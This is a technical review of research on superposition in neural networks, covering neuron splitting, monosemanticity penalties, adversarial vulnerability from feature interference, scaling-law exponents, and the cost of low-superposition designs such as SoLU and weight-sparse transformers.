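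$$|u|^p+|v|^p=1.$$

With $p=2$, only the overall size of the push matters, so mixtures work as well as pure directions. With a larger $p$, mixtures have to be bigger to have the same effect.

The median $p$ in the main model was 2.30 for directions that stand for concepts such as gender, wealth or a programming language, 2.19 for directions from a sparse autoencoder, and 1.97 to 2.02 for three kinds of control direction. The difference appeared in all six models and under many variations of the method, but it is small. At $p=2.3$, an even mixture has to be only about 5% larger than a pure push. The true value may be higher, because the candidate directions probably don't match the model's features exactly. In a toy model with known features, $p$ was between 3 and 3.4, and it fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when the directions were moderately misaligned.

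A quadratic response, with $p=2$, can't favour more directions than the stream has dimensions. A higher $p$ removes this one obstacle to computation in superposition, but it doesn't show that a model favours more directions than dimensions. The main experiment used 33 concept directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. As an alternative to error correction, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest that the models may push unusual activations back towards familiar ones. In preliminary experiments, they found directions with a high $p$ that didn't otherwise behave like features.

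### The missing count

Small networks can learn to compute more features than they have neurons, at least when the loss tolerates many small errors or an output step removes them. For language models, nobody has yet shown that a single layer computes more features than it has neurons and that later layers use them. The Pythia model with 1 billion parameters has 8,192 neurons per layer, so showing this would require finding at least 8,193 features computed by one layer. Each would have to be a feature that no linear readout of the layer's input already provides, and changing it would have to change the model's predictions in the expected way.

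Compound words would be a natural place to start, because researchers can list thousands of them and predict how each should affect the model's next-token prediction. They could repeat the swap test by moving the activations for "social security" onto the neurons for "prime factors" and checking whether the model continues the text as if the input were about arithmetic.

The result would help estimate how much larger a model would have to be to avoid superposition. If the count were well below the number of neurons, a model without superposition might need a much wider residual stream but few additional neurons. If the count were several times the number of neurons, the model would need several times as many neurons, unless it could do without some of those features.

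## Whether interference helps or harms at a fixed budget

The capability argument compares superposition with leaving features out. When features are rare and the number of neurons is fixed, superposition works better. But a network might do better still if the same budget allowed more neurons and less overlap.

In the example of two features competing for one dimension, a second dimension would bring the error to zero. Sharing one dimension captures 99% of that improvement if each feature is active on 1% of inputs, but only half of it if each is active half the time. Superposition is better than dropping a feature in both cases. Dedicated dimensions would be better still if they required no extra resources, and their advantage depends on how often the features are active together.

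### Splitting neurons without adding weights

Kong and colleagues tested whether a network can get extra neurons within the same budget, which they define as the number of nonzero weights. They start with a partly trained network and split each hidden neuron into two or more sub-neurons. They divide the original neuron's incoming weights among its sub-neurons, with no overlap, and give each sub-neuron a copy of the original's bias and outgoing weights. Those copies put the network over budget, so the method deletes the smallest weights until the total returns to its original value, and then training continues.

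Suppose a neuron should fire when four inputs $a_1,\dots,a_4$ are all on, or when four others $b_1,\dots,b_4$ are all on. With weights of 1 and a bias of −3, it computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a_1+a_2+a_3+a_4+b_1+b_2+b_3+b_4-3).$$

If two of the $a$ inputs and two of the $b$ inputs are on, the neuron outputs 1, the same as for one complete group. If we split it into one sub-neuron for the $a$ inputs and one for the $b$ inputs, each computes $2-3=-1$, and the ReLU sets both to zero. The split removes the false alarm and keeps the number of incoming weights at eight.

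The main demonstration has eight such groups, called clauses, with four inputs each. The network has to detect whether at least one clause is complete. This is true of half the examples, so guessing scores 50%. Kong and colleagues trained a network with eight neurons, split each neuron in two, and trained it further. They compared it with an unsplit network that had the same number of nonzero weights.

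| Network | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Dense, 8 neurons | 78.7% |
| Split at random, 16 neurons | 88.7% |
| Split so that each clause's inputs stay together, 16 neurons | 99.4% |

The informed split requires knowing the clauses in advance, which nobody does for real data, so the random split is the more relevant result. Kong and colleagues explain it by counting collisions, meaning neurons that receive all the inputs of two different clauses. In the dense network, every neuron receives everything, so every pair of clauses collides on every neuron. If each neuron splits into $\alpha$ parts and each clause has $k$ inputs, a given sub-neuron receives all $2k$ inputs of a pair with probability of about $\alpha^{-2k}$. There are $\alpha$ times as many neurons, so the expected number of collisions falls to a fraction

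$$\alpha\cdot\alpha^{-2k}=\alpha^{-(2k-1)}$$

of its old value. For $\alpha=2$ and $k=4$ that is 1/128.

This count makes random splitting look better than it is, because a network with no connections would also have no collisions. A sub-neuron also needs all four inputs of a clause to compute that clause by itself. When 32 inputs are split at random into two halves, a given clause's inputs stay together only about 10% of the time. With eight parent neurons, on average between three and four of the eight clauses would have no sub-neuron that receives all their inputs. Kong and colleagues derive a condition for covering every clause, which requires about 41 neurons before splitting for a 95% chance of success. Accuracy rose even in a much smaller network, presumably because several sub-neurons can each contribute partial evidence for a clause. In the randomly split network's weights, the pattern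 for a single clause is often spread over several sub-neurons, which fits this explanation.

In shorter runs on the same task, splitting also reduced the measured overlap. Total capacity, as Scherlis and colleagues define it, rose from 3.9 to 6.8 with random splits and 7.0 with informed ones. The average cosine similarity between neurons' weights fell from 0.29 to 0.17 and 0.15 respectively. Some of that fall is automatic, since two sub-neurons with no shared inputs have a dot product of zero whatever they have learned, so the accuracy figures are better evidence.

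The task also suits splitting unusually well. In the examples with a complete clause, 8 to 12 of the 32 inputs are on, so partly complete clauses constantly interfere with each other. If a language model's features are active much less often, separating them would help less.

### Images, and what the extra neurons are worth

Kong and colleagues then tested image classification. In most of these tests, the classifier receives a list of numbers from CLIP, a pretrained image encoder that stays fixed, instead of the image itself. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

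| Neurons before splitting | Dense | Split at random |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.7% | 51.3% |
| 8 | 57.8% | 65.9% |
| 16 | 69.7% | 72.8% |
| 32 | 76.4% | 77.1% |
| 64 | 78.6% | 78.8% |
| 128 | 79.2% | 79.3% |

The gain is large for the narrowest network and nearly zero for the widest. Results on 100 ImageNet classes follow the same pattern, rising from 38.5% to 60.3% with three neurons and from 88.6% to 89.2% with 16. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a five-layer classifier gained 0.9 points with six neurons per layer and 0.1 points with 16. Splits designed to keep related inputs together did about as well as random ones, so the method for finding related inputs probably missed the real features.

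Random splitting could keep helping in larger models if they also have proportionally more useful features. Kong and colleagues varied the number of CIFAR-100 classes along with the width, using classes as a rough stand-in for features. Splitting added 0.8 points with 10 neurons and 40 classes, and 0.9 with 25 neurons and 100 classes, which is the same four classes per neuron. With 25 neurons and only 40 classes, it added about 0.15. The ratio of features to neurons therefore seems to matter more than the width itself.

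The classifier with 32 neurons gives the most useful measure of the effect's size. After each neuron was split into four, it matched a dense classifier with about 1.2 times as many nonzero weights, which would have about 38 neurons. The 128 sparse neurons therefore performed about as well as 38 dense ones, while using no more nonzero weights than the original 32. This gain is real but far from fourfold. It amounts to about 4,000 fewer weights than the matching dense classifier, and none of these counts include the encoder, which does most of the processing.

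A control experiment shows that avoiding collisions isn't the only source of the gain. Each sub-neuron received the same number of incoming weights, but from inputs chosen independently, so sub-neurons from one parent could share some inputs and miss others. With eight original neurons, the control reached 64.8%, compared with 65.8% for the disjoint split and 57.8% for the dense network, so most of the gain didn't require disjoint inputs. With 32 original neurons, the control scored 76.0%, slightly below the dense network, while the disjoint split scored 77.1%. The control probably helped in the eight-neuron case because a classifier with eight neurons has to build all 100 class scores from eight numbers, and adding neurons eases that bottleneck however the inputs are divided.

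Even if the extra neurons add no weights, the network has to store more activations while it runs. It also has to record which sub-neuron each weight belongs to, although this takes only $\log_2\alpha$ bits per weight. Ordinary hardware gains little from weights that are zero in irregular places. Kong and colleagues therefore tried a regular pattern that recent NVIDIA chips support, in which two of every four weights are zero. It did almost as well as random splitting (61.7% against 61.9%, with the dense network at 53.9%), but they didn't report running times or test transformers. Weight-sparse transformers apply a similar idea to language models, while expert models add neurons and keep the amount of arithmetic fixed.

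### Training towards or away from monosemantic neurons

Some researchers have tested this more directly by training networks to have more or fewer monosemantic neurons and checking whether performance improves. Their results conflict, mainly because the studies changed different things.

Wang, Di and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Emergence*, started from the observation that larger language models seem to rely less on monosemantic neurons. As in the tests by Gurnee and colleagues, switching off a neuron for French hurt a small Pythia model more than a large one. They suggested that having fewer such neurons is part of what makes large models good, and that suppressing them should therefore improve small ones. (A larger model may simply have more backups for French.)

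Their method gives each neuron a score on each input,

$$\phi=\frac{(z-\bar z)^2}{S^2},$$

where $z$ is the neuron's activation, $\bar z$ its average and $S^2$ its variance. In each batch, the method takes the neuron with the highest score and replaces its activation with the average, so that later layers have to manage without it. It also reverses the gradient that flows back through the neuron, which trains the neuron to respond less strongly.

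The improvements were small. BERT, an early transformer language model, improved from 79.6 to 80.2 on a standard set of language tasks, or to 80.5 with tuned settings. Three sizes of an image classifier gained between 0 and 0.2 points, or 0.1 to 0.3 with tuning. According to the paper's analysis, one of the simpler comparison methods should make neurons *more* monosemantic, yet it reached 79.8 on the language tasks and matched the untuned main method on the two larger image models. This makes it doubtful that the loss of monosemantic neurons caused the gains.

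A more basic problem is that the score measures rarity. An on/off neuron that fires with probability $q$ scores $(1-q)/q$ when it fires. A neuron for one feature that appears on 2% of inputs scores 49, and so does a neuron for two unrelated features that appear on 1% each and never together. Suppressing high scores therefore suppresses rare, strong responses of any kind, which may act as regularization.

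*Learning Towards Emergence* applied the idea to pretraining Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters, penalizing the top 2% of scores in two middle layers. Average accuracy on three benchmarks, without worked examples in the prompt, rose by 1.1, 0.9 and 1.1 points. At 410 million parameters, ordinary dropout gave the same average. The runs used a tenth of the usual training steps, and the penalty acted on the outputs of whole transformer blocks, where little forces features to line up with single coordinates. The result is compatible with a small benefit from regularization and provides little evidence about superposition.

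Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, argued the reverse. They first showed that monosemanticity, measured from neurons' weights and biases, does not change consistently with model size. Pythia's 1-billion-parameter model is less monosemantic than its 1.4-billion-parameter model, and the two largest GPT-2 models are more monosemantic than GPT-2 medium. They then fine-tuned Llama models with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and added a penalty that makes activations less correlated.

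The effects were larger here. Across three models and three tests of behaviour, judged by GPT-3.5, the penalty improved on plain preference optimization by 1 to 13 percentage points. On the toxicity test, it raised Llama 2 7B from 44% to 56% and Llama 3 8B from 56% to 57%, while a simple L1 penalty raised Llama 3 8B to 58%. Yan and colleagues suggest that the penalty mainly limits overfitting to small sets of preferences.

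But uncorrelated neurons needn't be monosemantic. If a 45-degree rotation spreads two independent, equally variable features over two neurons, both neurons are polysemantic but their activations are uncorrelated. The penalty is the same for this arrangement as for one with a neuron for each feature. So Wang and colleagues, who suppressed rare responses, and Yan and colleagues, who reduced correlations, could both have improved their models even if neither group was right about monosemanticity.

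Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Interpretability*, changed the features more directly, and their results suggest that whether interference helps or harms depends on the test. They trained an image network by contrastive learning, which pulls different views of the same image together, and made a second version whose final features can't be negative. This constraint makes the features sparse, and most of them respond to a single class each. A simple classifier trained on 100 ImageNet classes scored 66.8% with the ordinary features and 66.7% with the constrained ones. When 90% of the training labels were wrong, it scored 34.4% with the ordinary features and 48.1% with the constrained ones. On CIFAR-100, the constrained features scored 1.7 points lower than the ordinary ones with clean labels, but 9.2 points higher when 90% of the labels were wrong.

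Cleaner features hurt performance only slightly on clean data and helped a lot when the classifier could overfit to bad labels. However, the constraint changes the sparsity of the features as well as their meaning, so the study can't show which change protects against noise.

### Interference under attack

Superposition works because collisions are rare on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can choose inputs that make them common. Average loss doesn't measure this vulnerability. In the 2022 toy models, superposition made the network more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples, and vulnerability rose and fell with the number of features per dimension. Elhage and colleagues hesitated to say how much of the problem in real networks comes from superposition, since there are other good explanations.

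A rough calculation gives an effect of about this size. Suppose $N$ feature directions of length 1 spread evenly over $d$ dimensions, and an attacker may change the feature strengths by a vector of length $\epsilon$. If the target feature has a dimension to itself, the best attack raises that feature alone and moves its reading by $\epsilon$. If directions overlap, the attacker can change every feature in proportion to its overlap with the target, which moves the reading by

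$$\epsilon\sqrt{\sum_j (w_i\cdot w_j)^2}=\epsilon\sqrt{N/d}.$$

With ten features per dimension, the reading moves about 3.2 times as far. This estimate ignores the ReLU, which blocks some of the change, but it shows that many small overlaps add up when someone chooses all their signs.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the relationship between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in both directions. They first trained 30 toy autoencoders with 100 features and 20 dimensions, varying how often the features were active. Models with more features per dimension were more vulnerable, except for a clear dip in vulnerability where features sat in opposite pairs. Changing how often features are active also changes the test inputs, but Gorton and Lewis argue that this should, if anything, hide the effect. They then trained new models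 on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs. These models were more robust but represented fewer features in the same 20 dimensions. In one pair of models that they examined closely, the ordinary model had about twice as much overlap between features as the robust one.

Their evidence from a real network is weaker. They fitted sparse autoencoders to versions of the image classifier ResNet18 that others had trained to resist attacks of different strengths. The more robust the network, the better an autoencoder reconstructed its activations at a given sparsity. Gorton and Lewis read this as less superposition and say they can't think of another explanation. But activations that vary along fewer directions would also be easier to reconstruct, whether or not features overlap. Gorton and Lewis also had no way to change superposition directly in ResNet18, so they couldn't test whether reducing it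 makes the network more robust.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out what a successful attack should look like. In their toy task, each input contains evidence for several classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. A linear network squeezes the evidence into fewer dimensions than there are classes and then reads out a score for each class. If $W_e$ is the matrix that does the squeezing, and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the readout directions for the true class and the attacker's target, the most effective small change to the input is proportional to

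$$W_e^\top(w_k-w_j).$$

The attack changes the evidence for every class whose direction lines up with this difference, including classes unrelated to either one. Attacks found by an ordinary search matched the formula closely, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions.

This match is less impressive than it looks because the search follows gradients and the formula is the gradient of the score difference in a linear network, so the match would hold without superposition too. A more informative result, which Shi and colleagues recount, is that attacks failed once there were as many dimensions as classes. In this task an attack counts only if the correct answer stays the same. Overlap between directions lets an attacker change the scores without changing the correct answer. If no directions overlap and the network weights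 all evidence equally, the scores can change only when the evidence does, so any change that flips the network's answer also flips the correct one.

Stevinson and colleagues also found that attacks made for one model worked more often on another when the two models arranged their features more similarly, with success rates rising from 5% to 98%. In image transformers with a narrow layer before the classifier, they found that attacks had the structure the theory predicts. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that a network without it could still be vulnerable to other attacks.

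Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training sometimes increased their entropy-based count of effective features while making the network more robust. This happened on simple tasks with plenty of capacity. On harder tasks, or in smaller networks, the count fell, as Gorton and Lewis would expect. Bereska and colleagues take these results as evidence against the idea that superposition causes vulnerability.

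The conflict may be smaller than it seems, because the feature count doesn't measure interference. A network with spare capacity could add features along directions that barely overlap, and an attacker would gain little from them. The count also rises when a network uses its existing features more evenly. Still, the result rules out using the feature count alone as a guide to robustness.

Splitting neurons would allow a cleaner test because it reduces overlap without changing the data or the training objective. If attackers largely exploit interference, a split network should withstand stronger attacks than a dense one with the same number of nonzero weights. Kong and colleagues measured only accuracy on unattacked inputs, so they may have missed some of the benefit of the extra neurons.

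## What scaling laws say about superposition and capability

Language models improve steadily as they grow. Their loss falls roughly as a power of their size, a pattern called a scaling law. If overlap between features produces this pattern, then superposition affects how much a model gains from each increase in size. For a model of width $m$, the law has the form

$$L = L_0 + \frac{C}{m^{\beta}},$$

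where $L_0$ is the loss that extra width can't remove. The exponent $\beta$ sets how quickly the rest shrinks. With an exponent of 1, doubling the width halves it.

### Features left out and features that overlap

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) derived scaling exponents for layers with weak and strong superposition. They used the toy autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues, with features that differ in how often they are active, and controlled superposition through weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Training has few chances to push the weights of rare features back up, so under strong decay only the common features keep a direction. The reverse setting, weight growth, keeps the weights of rare features large, which forces their directions to overlap.

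With weak superposition, the layer stores roughly the $m$ most common features and drops the others. Suppose feature $i$ is active with probability $p_i = c\,i^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is greater than 1. A dropped feature causes an error whenever it appears, so the loss is proportional to the total frequency of the dropped features:

$$\sum_{i>m} c\,i^{-\alpha}\;\approx\;\int_m^\infty c\,i^{-\alpha}\,di\;=\;\frac{c}{\alpha-1}\,m^{-(\alpha-1)}.$$

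The exponent is $\alpha-1$, so it comes directly from the data. If feature frequencies don't follow a power law, the loss doesn't either.

With strong superposition, every feature has a direction, and the error comes from overlap. To find the typical overlap of two random directions of length 1, we can rotate the axes so that the first direction is $(1,0,\dots,0)$. The dot product is then the first coordinate of the second direction. That direction's $m$ squared coordinates add up to 1, and on average they are all equal, so the mean squared overlap is $1/m$. If $s$ other features are active, their contributions to a reading have random signs and their squares add up, which gives an expected squared error of about

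$$\frac{s\,\langle x^2\rangle}{m},$$

where $\langle x^2\rangle$ is the average squared strength of an active feature. The feature frequencies affect $s$, but the exponent stays at 1.

Training can't make the directions overlap much less than random ones do. Guo and colleagues use the Welch bound, by which the mean squared overlap of $n$ directions in $m$ dimensions is at least $(n-m)/(m(n-1))$. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the minimum is 0.0009, and random directions give 0.001.

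This derivation leaves out the ReLU, but the trained toy models had an exponent close to 1 for a broad range of frequency distributions. When frequencies fell steeply, the exponent rose to about $2(\alpha-1)$. A layer that recovered the $m^2$ most common features and missed the rest would have the same exponent. The table shows how much of the removable loss disappears when the width doubles.

| How fast frequencies fall | Weak superposition | Strong superposition |
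|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 1.1$ | 7% | 50% |
| $\alpha = 1.5$ | 29% | 50% |
| $\alpha = 2$ | 50% | 75% |

In the toy model, then, superposition makes extra width more valuable, most of all when there are many moderately rare features. (The two laws also imply a width multiple, which depends on $\alpha$.)

However, the 1/width law holds only above a minimum width. Weight growth makes a layer store every feature, but in Guo and colleagues' models, training determined how many were stored. Well below their critical width, the models dropped most features, and widening them slightly barely reduced the loss.

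### The exponent in language models

Liu and colleagues compared the theory with real models by examining the output head, the last matrix in a language model, which turns the final activations into a score for every token. They treated each token as a feature and its row in the matrix as the feature's direction. Vocabularies contain tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, but the activations have only a few thousand dimensions, so the rows have to overlap.

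In four families of open models, every token had a direction of appreciable length, and the mean squared overlap fell roughly as $1/m$. The loss fell as a power of width, with a fitted exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. Published results for Chinchilla, a family of models DeepMind trained to study scaling, gave an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

The toy model uses squared error and language models use cross-entropy, but small interference has a similar effect on both. Suppose a model's token probabilities $q_i$ would be correct without interference, and interference adds an independent random error with variance $\sigma^2$ to each score. The first-order effects on the loss cancel, and the expected increase is about

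$$\tfrac12\,\sigma^2\Big(1-\sum_i q_i^2\Big).$$

If $\sigma^2$ is proportional to $1/m$, so is the added loss.

The agreement is impressive because the theory predicts the exponent in advance. The theory also fits what we know about tokens. Word frequencies are roughly proportional to one over rank, so $\alpha$ is close to 1, and a head that stored only $m$ tokens without overlap would gain very little from extra width.

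The exponent is much weaker evidence about the other layers. Nobody knows how quickly the frequencies of a model's internal features fall. If they fell with $\alpha = 1.91$, layers with no superposition would also produce an exponent of 0.91. The measured overlap doesn't help much either, because an untrained head with random rows would show the same $1/m$ pattern. Shi and colleagues therefore argue that measurements of the head don't identify what drives scaling in the rest of the network. They see the matching exponent as a reason to test whether interference predicts the loss.

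The NeurIPS 2025 award committee named the paper a runner-up for best paper and wrote that superposition "constitutes the primary mechanism governing these laws". That claim goes beyond the evidence. The paper's abstract proposes more cautiously that superposition "can be a key contributor to loss", although it ends by calling superposition a central driver.

### Depth, averaging and data

Larger language models are usually deeper as well as wider. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) found that loss also falls in inverse proportion to depth. They think this is probably because many layers do similar work and their errors average out. Averaging $\ell$ independent estimates divides the squared error by $\ell$, and doesn't require features to overlap. If width and depth grow together, a fit to width alone will attribute some of the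 benefit of depth to width, and the 2025 fit did not separate the two.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, give them separate terms:

$$L - L_0 = \frac{P}{m}+\frac{Q}{\ell}+R\,D^{-1/3},$$

where $\ell$ is the number of layers, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $P$, $Q$ and $R$ are fitted constants. The formula fits the Chinchilla results well. Liu and Gore concede that the evidence from Pythia is less conclusive for width and depth, where they fitted three coefficients to six models. In a third family, Farseer, width and depth are exactly proportional, so the data can't distinguish their effects at all.

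By this formula, interference would account for only a third of the removable loss in a compute-optimal transformer, even if it caused the whole width term. A transformer has about $12m^2\ell$ parameters, so the width term is twice the depth term at the best shape for a given number of parameters. When compute is divided optimally between model size and training data, the training term equals the width and depth terms combined. The training, width and depth terms are therefore in the ratio 3:2:1.

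Extra width can also reduce error by averaging. If $m$ neurons each gave an independent noisy estimate of the same quantity, the squared error of their average would fall as $1/m$ without any superposition. Liu and colleagues discuss other theories that predict a 1/width law.

Liu and Gore write that the mainstream explanation of scaling is still that the power laws come from the data, because models learn common things first and the frequencies of the rest follow a power law. They cite Cagnetta and others, who used the statistics of language to predict an exponent of 0.14 to 0.19 for the amount of training data. That prediction matches early training, but the exponent later in training is closer to 1/3. Liu and Gore suggest that both kinds of theory may be right, each for a different stage of training.

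*Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) gives another explanation of why width helps, based on competition between tasks. Common tasks take up a narrow model's capacity first. Extra width leaves room for rare tasks and reduces the interference that can stop a model from retaining what it learned from a few scattered examples. In the paper's experiments, only the larger models learned tasks of every frequency. In this account, part of the gain from width comes from learning things that a narrower model leaves out, much as in the weak-superposition regime.

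### Faster learning through a bottleneck

Superposition might also affect how quickly a model learns. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, using a student network that learns to imitate a fixed teacher. The input has 1,024 sparse features. Feature $i$ appears with frequency proportional to $i^{-a}$, and the teacher multiplies it by $i^{-b}$.

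One student has a separate dimension for every feature. It learns each feature at a speed proportional to that feature's frequency, so after time $t$ it has learned roughly the first $t^{1/a}$ features. The remaining loss comes from the others:

$$\sum_{i>t^{1/a}} i^{-(a+2b)}\;\propto\;t^{-(a+2b-1)/a}.$$

In the other student, a fixed random matrix compresses the features into a smaller number of dimensions, $K$. The student trains a $K\times K$ matrix in that space, and the transpose of the random matrix maps the result back. With $K$ equal to 128, 256 or 512, the student's loss fell roughly as $1/t$ in the middle of training, whatever the values of $a$ and $b$.

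For $a=1.1$ and $b=0$, the exponent without superposition is only 0.09, so halving the loss takes about 2,000 times as many steps, compared with twice as many for an exponent of 1. Chen and colleagues describe the difference as a more than tenfold acceleration, but this is the ratio of the exponents, not of the total training times. The narrow student's advantage is temporary because it has too few dimensions and eventually stops improving, while the full-width student's loss continues towards zero.

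A narrow student also needs less arithmetic per step. Chen and colleagues estimated compute as the number of steps times $K^2$ and found that the best width depended on the compute budget, roughly doubling when the budget grew tenfold. So when compute is limited, more overlap can be worth accepting.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of width, because only the narrow student has a bias and a ReLU at its output. Chen and colleagues report that the exponent near 1 appears only with those two additions, and say they can't yet explain its value. They attribute the faster learning to the random matrix, which mixes common and rare features so that the student learns them all in parallel.

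But mixing alone can't be sufficient, because rotating the full-width space would also mix every feature into every dimension, and gradient descent would still produce exactly the same loss curve. The overlap between features must matter too. With $a=1.1$, the rarest feature is active on about 0.009% of inputs. An average input has one active feature, and in 512 dimensions the mean squared overlap between two features is about 0.2%. By a rough calculation that ignores the ReLU and bias, at the start of training with $b=0$ the rarest feature therefore gets about 22 times as much useful training signal through its overlap with other features as from its own appearances.

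How much overlapping features help each other depends on the task. The teacher multiplies every feature by a positive number, so a weight change that improves the output for one feature tends to improve it for the features that overlap with it. If half the features had to be multiplied by a negative number instead, much of this help would cancel out. Features in a language model play very different roles, so they may help each other much less.

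The exponent doesn't carry over to language models either. When Liu and Gore fitted the training-time exponent for four Pythia models instead of fixing it in advance, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37. They attribute these values to the softmax, which turns token scores into probabilities. Chen and colleagues' toy model doesn't have a softmax.

### The missing comparison

The direct test would be to train matched language models with and without superposition at several widths, with the same depth and data. Nobody appears to have done this. If interference causes the gains from width, the exponent relating loss to width should differ between the two groups. Changing how quickly feature frequencies fall in the training data should then change the exponent for models without superposition, but leave it near 1 for models with superposition unless frequencies fall steeply. Researchers would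 also need to plot loss against compute, because a model with a worse width exponent could still be the better choice if its extra neurons added little compute.

In Guo and colleagues' toy model, the loss from dropped features grows in proportion to the average number of active features, and the loss from interference grows roughly as the square of that number. Researchers could check which pattern better fits an existing language model's errors on different kinds of text, but they would need a trustworthy count of the active features.

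Most of the 2026 follow-up work comes from the same MIT group as the original paper, and mainly extends the toy models or fits new formulas to existing training runs. Guo and colleagues cite one related result from outside the group, by Sarkar and Deka, who trained narrow student models to imitate a language model. Below a critical width, the students' loss reached a floor, which Sarkar and Deka attribute to dropped features. This supports the idea that narrow models lose features, but it doesn't show that interference causes the remaining loss in wider ones.

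## What low-superposition language models have cost in practice

The closest evidence to a matched comparison comes from language models that researchers designed to have less superposition and then compared with ordinary ones. The disadvantages of these models are measured in different units, from model size to training tokens. None of the models eliminated superposition completely, so these figures mean little without some measure of how much superposition each design removed.

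### Softmax linear units

The earliest large attempt came from the Anthropic team behind *Toy Models of Superposition*, a few months before that paper. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the activation function in a transformer's MLP layers, the layers of neurons that alternate with attention layers. The new function, SoLU, multiplies each neuron's input by that neuron's share of a softmax over the layer:

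$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i\cdot\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}.$$

Inputs of 4, 0, 0 and 0 come out almost unchanged, while inputs of 1, 1, 1 and 1 come out as 1/4 each. A feature with its own neuron therefore passes through, while a feature spread over many neurons shrinks, so training favors features that line up with neurons.

With SoLU alone, neurons became much easier to interpret, but models performed like ordinary ones 30 to 50% smaller. A SoLU model would thus have to be roughly 1.4 to 2 times as large to match an ordinary one, or more, since larger models lost more. The team then removed this penalty by following the SoLU with a LayerNorm, a standard operation that rescales a layer's activations to a fixed overall size. The new models, which ranged from one layer to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters), performed like ordinary ones 0.95 to 1.05 times their size.

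Evaluators measured readability by looking at the texts on which a neuron fired most strongly, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They had a minute or two to find one rule that explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. In models of up to 40 layers, they found one for about 35% of ordinary neurons and 60% of SoLU neurons, compared with 33% and 42% at 64 layers. Each model contributed only 60 neurons, so the gap at 64 layers is about one standard error and could easily be due to chance.

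The LayerNorm probably reintroduced superposition. Its output doesn't depend on the size of its input, so when SoLU shrinks a spread-out feature and nothing else is active, the LayerNorm scales the feature back up. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". Many more of the weak activations were unrelated to either word after the LayerNorm than before it. The evaluators had looked only at strong activations, where this problem doesn't appear, and Elhage and colleagues later added a note saying they had become more pessimistic about the measure.

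The penalty of 30 to 50% is therefore the more informative price. Elhage and colleagues treat the recovery of performance, once the model could use superposition again, as circumstantial evidence that superposition is useful. But they had added the LayerNorm to improve optimization, and it may have done that too. (On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, the ordinary models still seemed to do better. That would fit the idea that rare facts suffer first, though SoLU seemed to do better on arithmetic.)

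### Holding most weights at zero

A later group at OpenAI restricted the connections between neurons. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code, leaving only about 1 weight in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest ones. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept started at 100% and fell to its target over the first half of training. They also limited activations, but only mildly, so that about one in four was nonzero.

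A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few places, so spreading a concept over many neurons uses up scarce connections. Most of the models had eight layers and a residual stream 2,048 wide. If they had the usual proportions of a transformer, the layers would have room for about 400 million weights, and 1 in 1,000 of those is 400,000.

To test whether this made the models easier to understand, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quote. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest part of the model that could still do the task with everything else frozen at its average value. At equal pretraining loss, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in the dense ones.

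The circuit for closing strings has nine connections and 12 nodes, each of which is either a neuron or a single channel of an attention layer or the residual stream. One neuron detects an opening quote. Another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

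Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues inferred that a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close the brackets wrongly. Long lists did cause this error, and they also caused it in dense models of similar capability, which is some evidence that the two kinds of model use similar algorithms. The same tokens also tend to be hard for both kinds to predict, with a correlation about as strong as that between two dense models trained from different seeds.

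In a model of fixed size, reducing the number of nonzero weights made circuits smaller but raised the loss. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both, partly because the positions of those weights carry information, as in the very wide, sparse network for computing ANDs. Specifying which of $N$ positions hold the $L$ nonzero weights takes on the order of $L\log N$ bits, so a wider model can express more with the same number of nonzero weights.

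### A hundred to a thousand times the compute

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable capability, for both training and inference. They think such models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier. They also found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. Barez and colleagues still listed this as a challenge a year later.

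Much of the factor probably comes from multiplications by zero, which ordinary hardware doesn't skip. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, the hardware does 1,000 multiplications for every useful one. A sparse model that needs as many nonzero weights as an equally capable dense model has in total therefore uses 1,000 times the arithmetic. If it needs a tenth as many, it uses 100 times the arithmetic. The published estimate doesn't separate out this effect, but the whole range could arise even if removing superposition required no extra useful computation.

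Training adds further waste, because the gradients and the optimizer's running averages stay dense even when the weights don't. Some of this waste may not be fixable, since Gao and colleagues argue that no hardware can handle scattered weights as efficiently as solid blocks. Longer training doesn't help much either, because it lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

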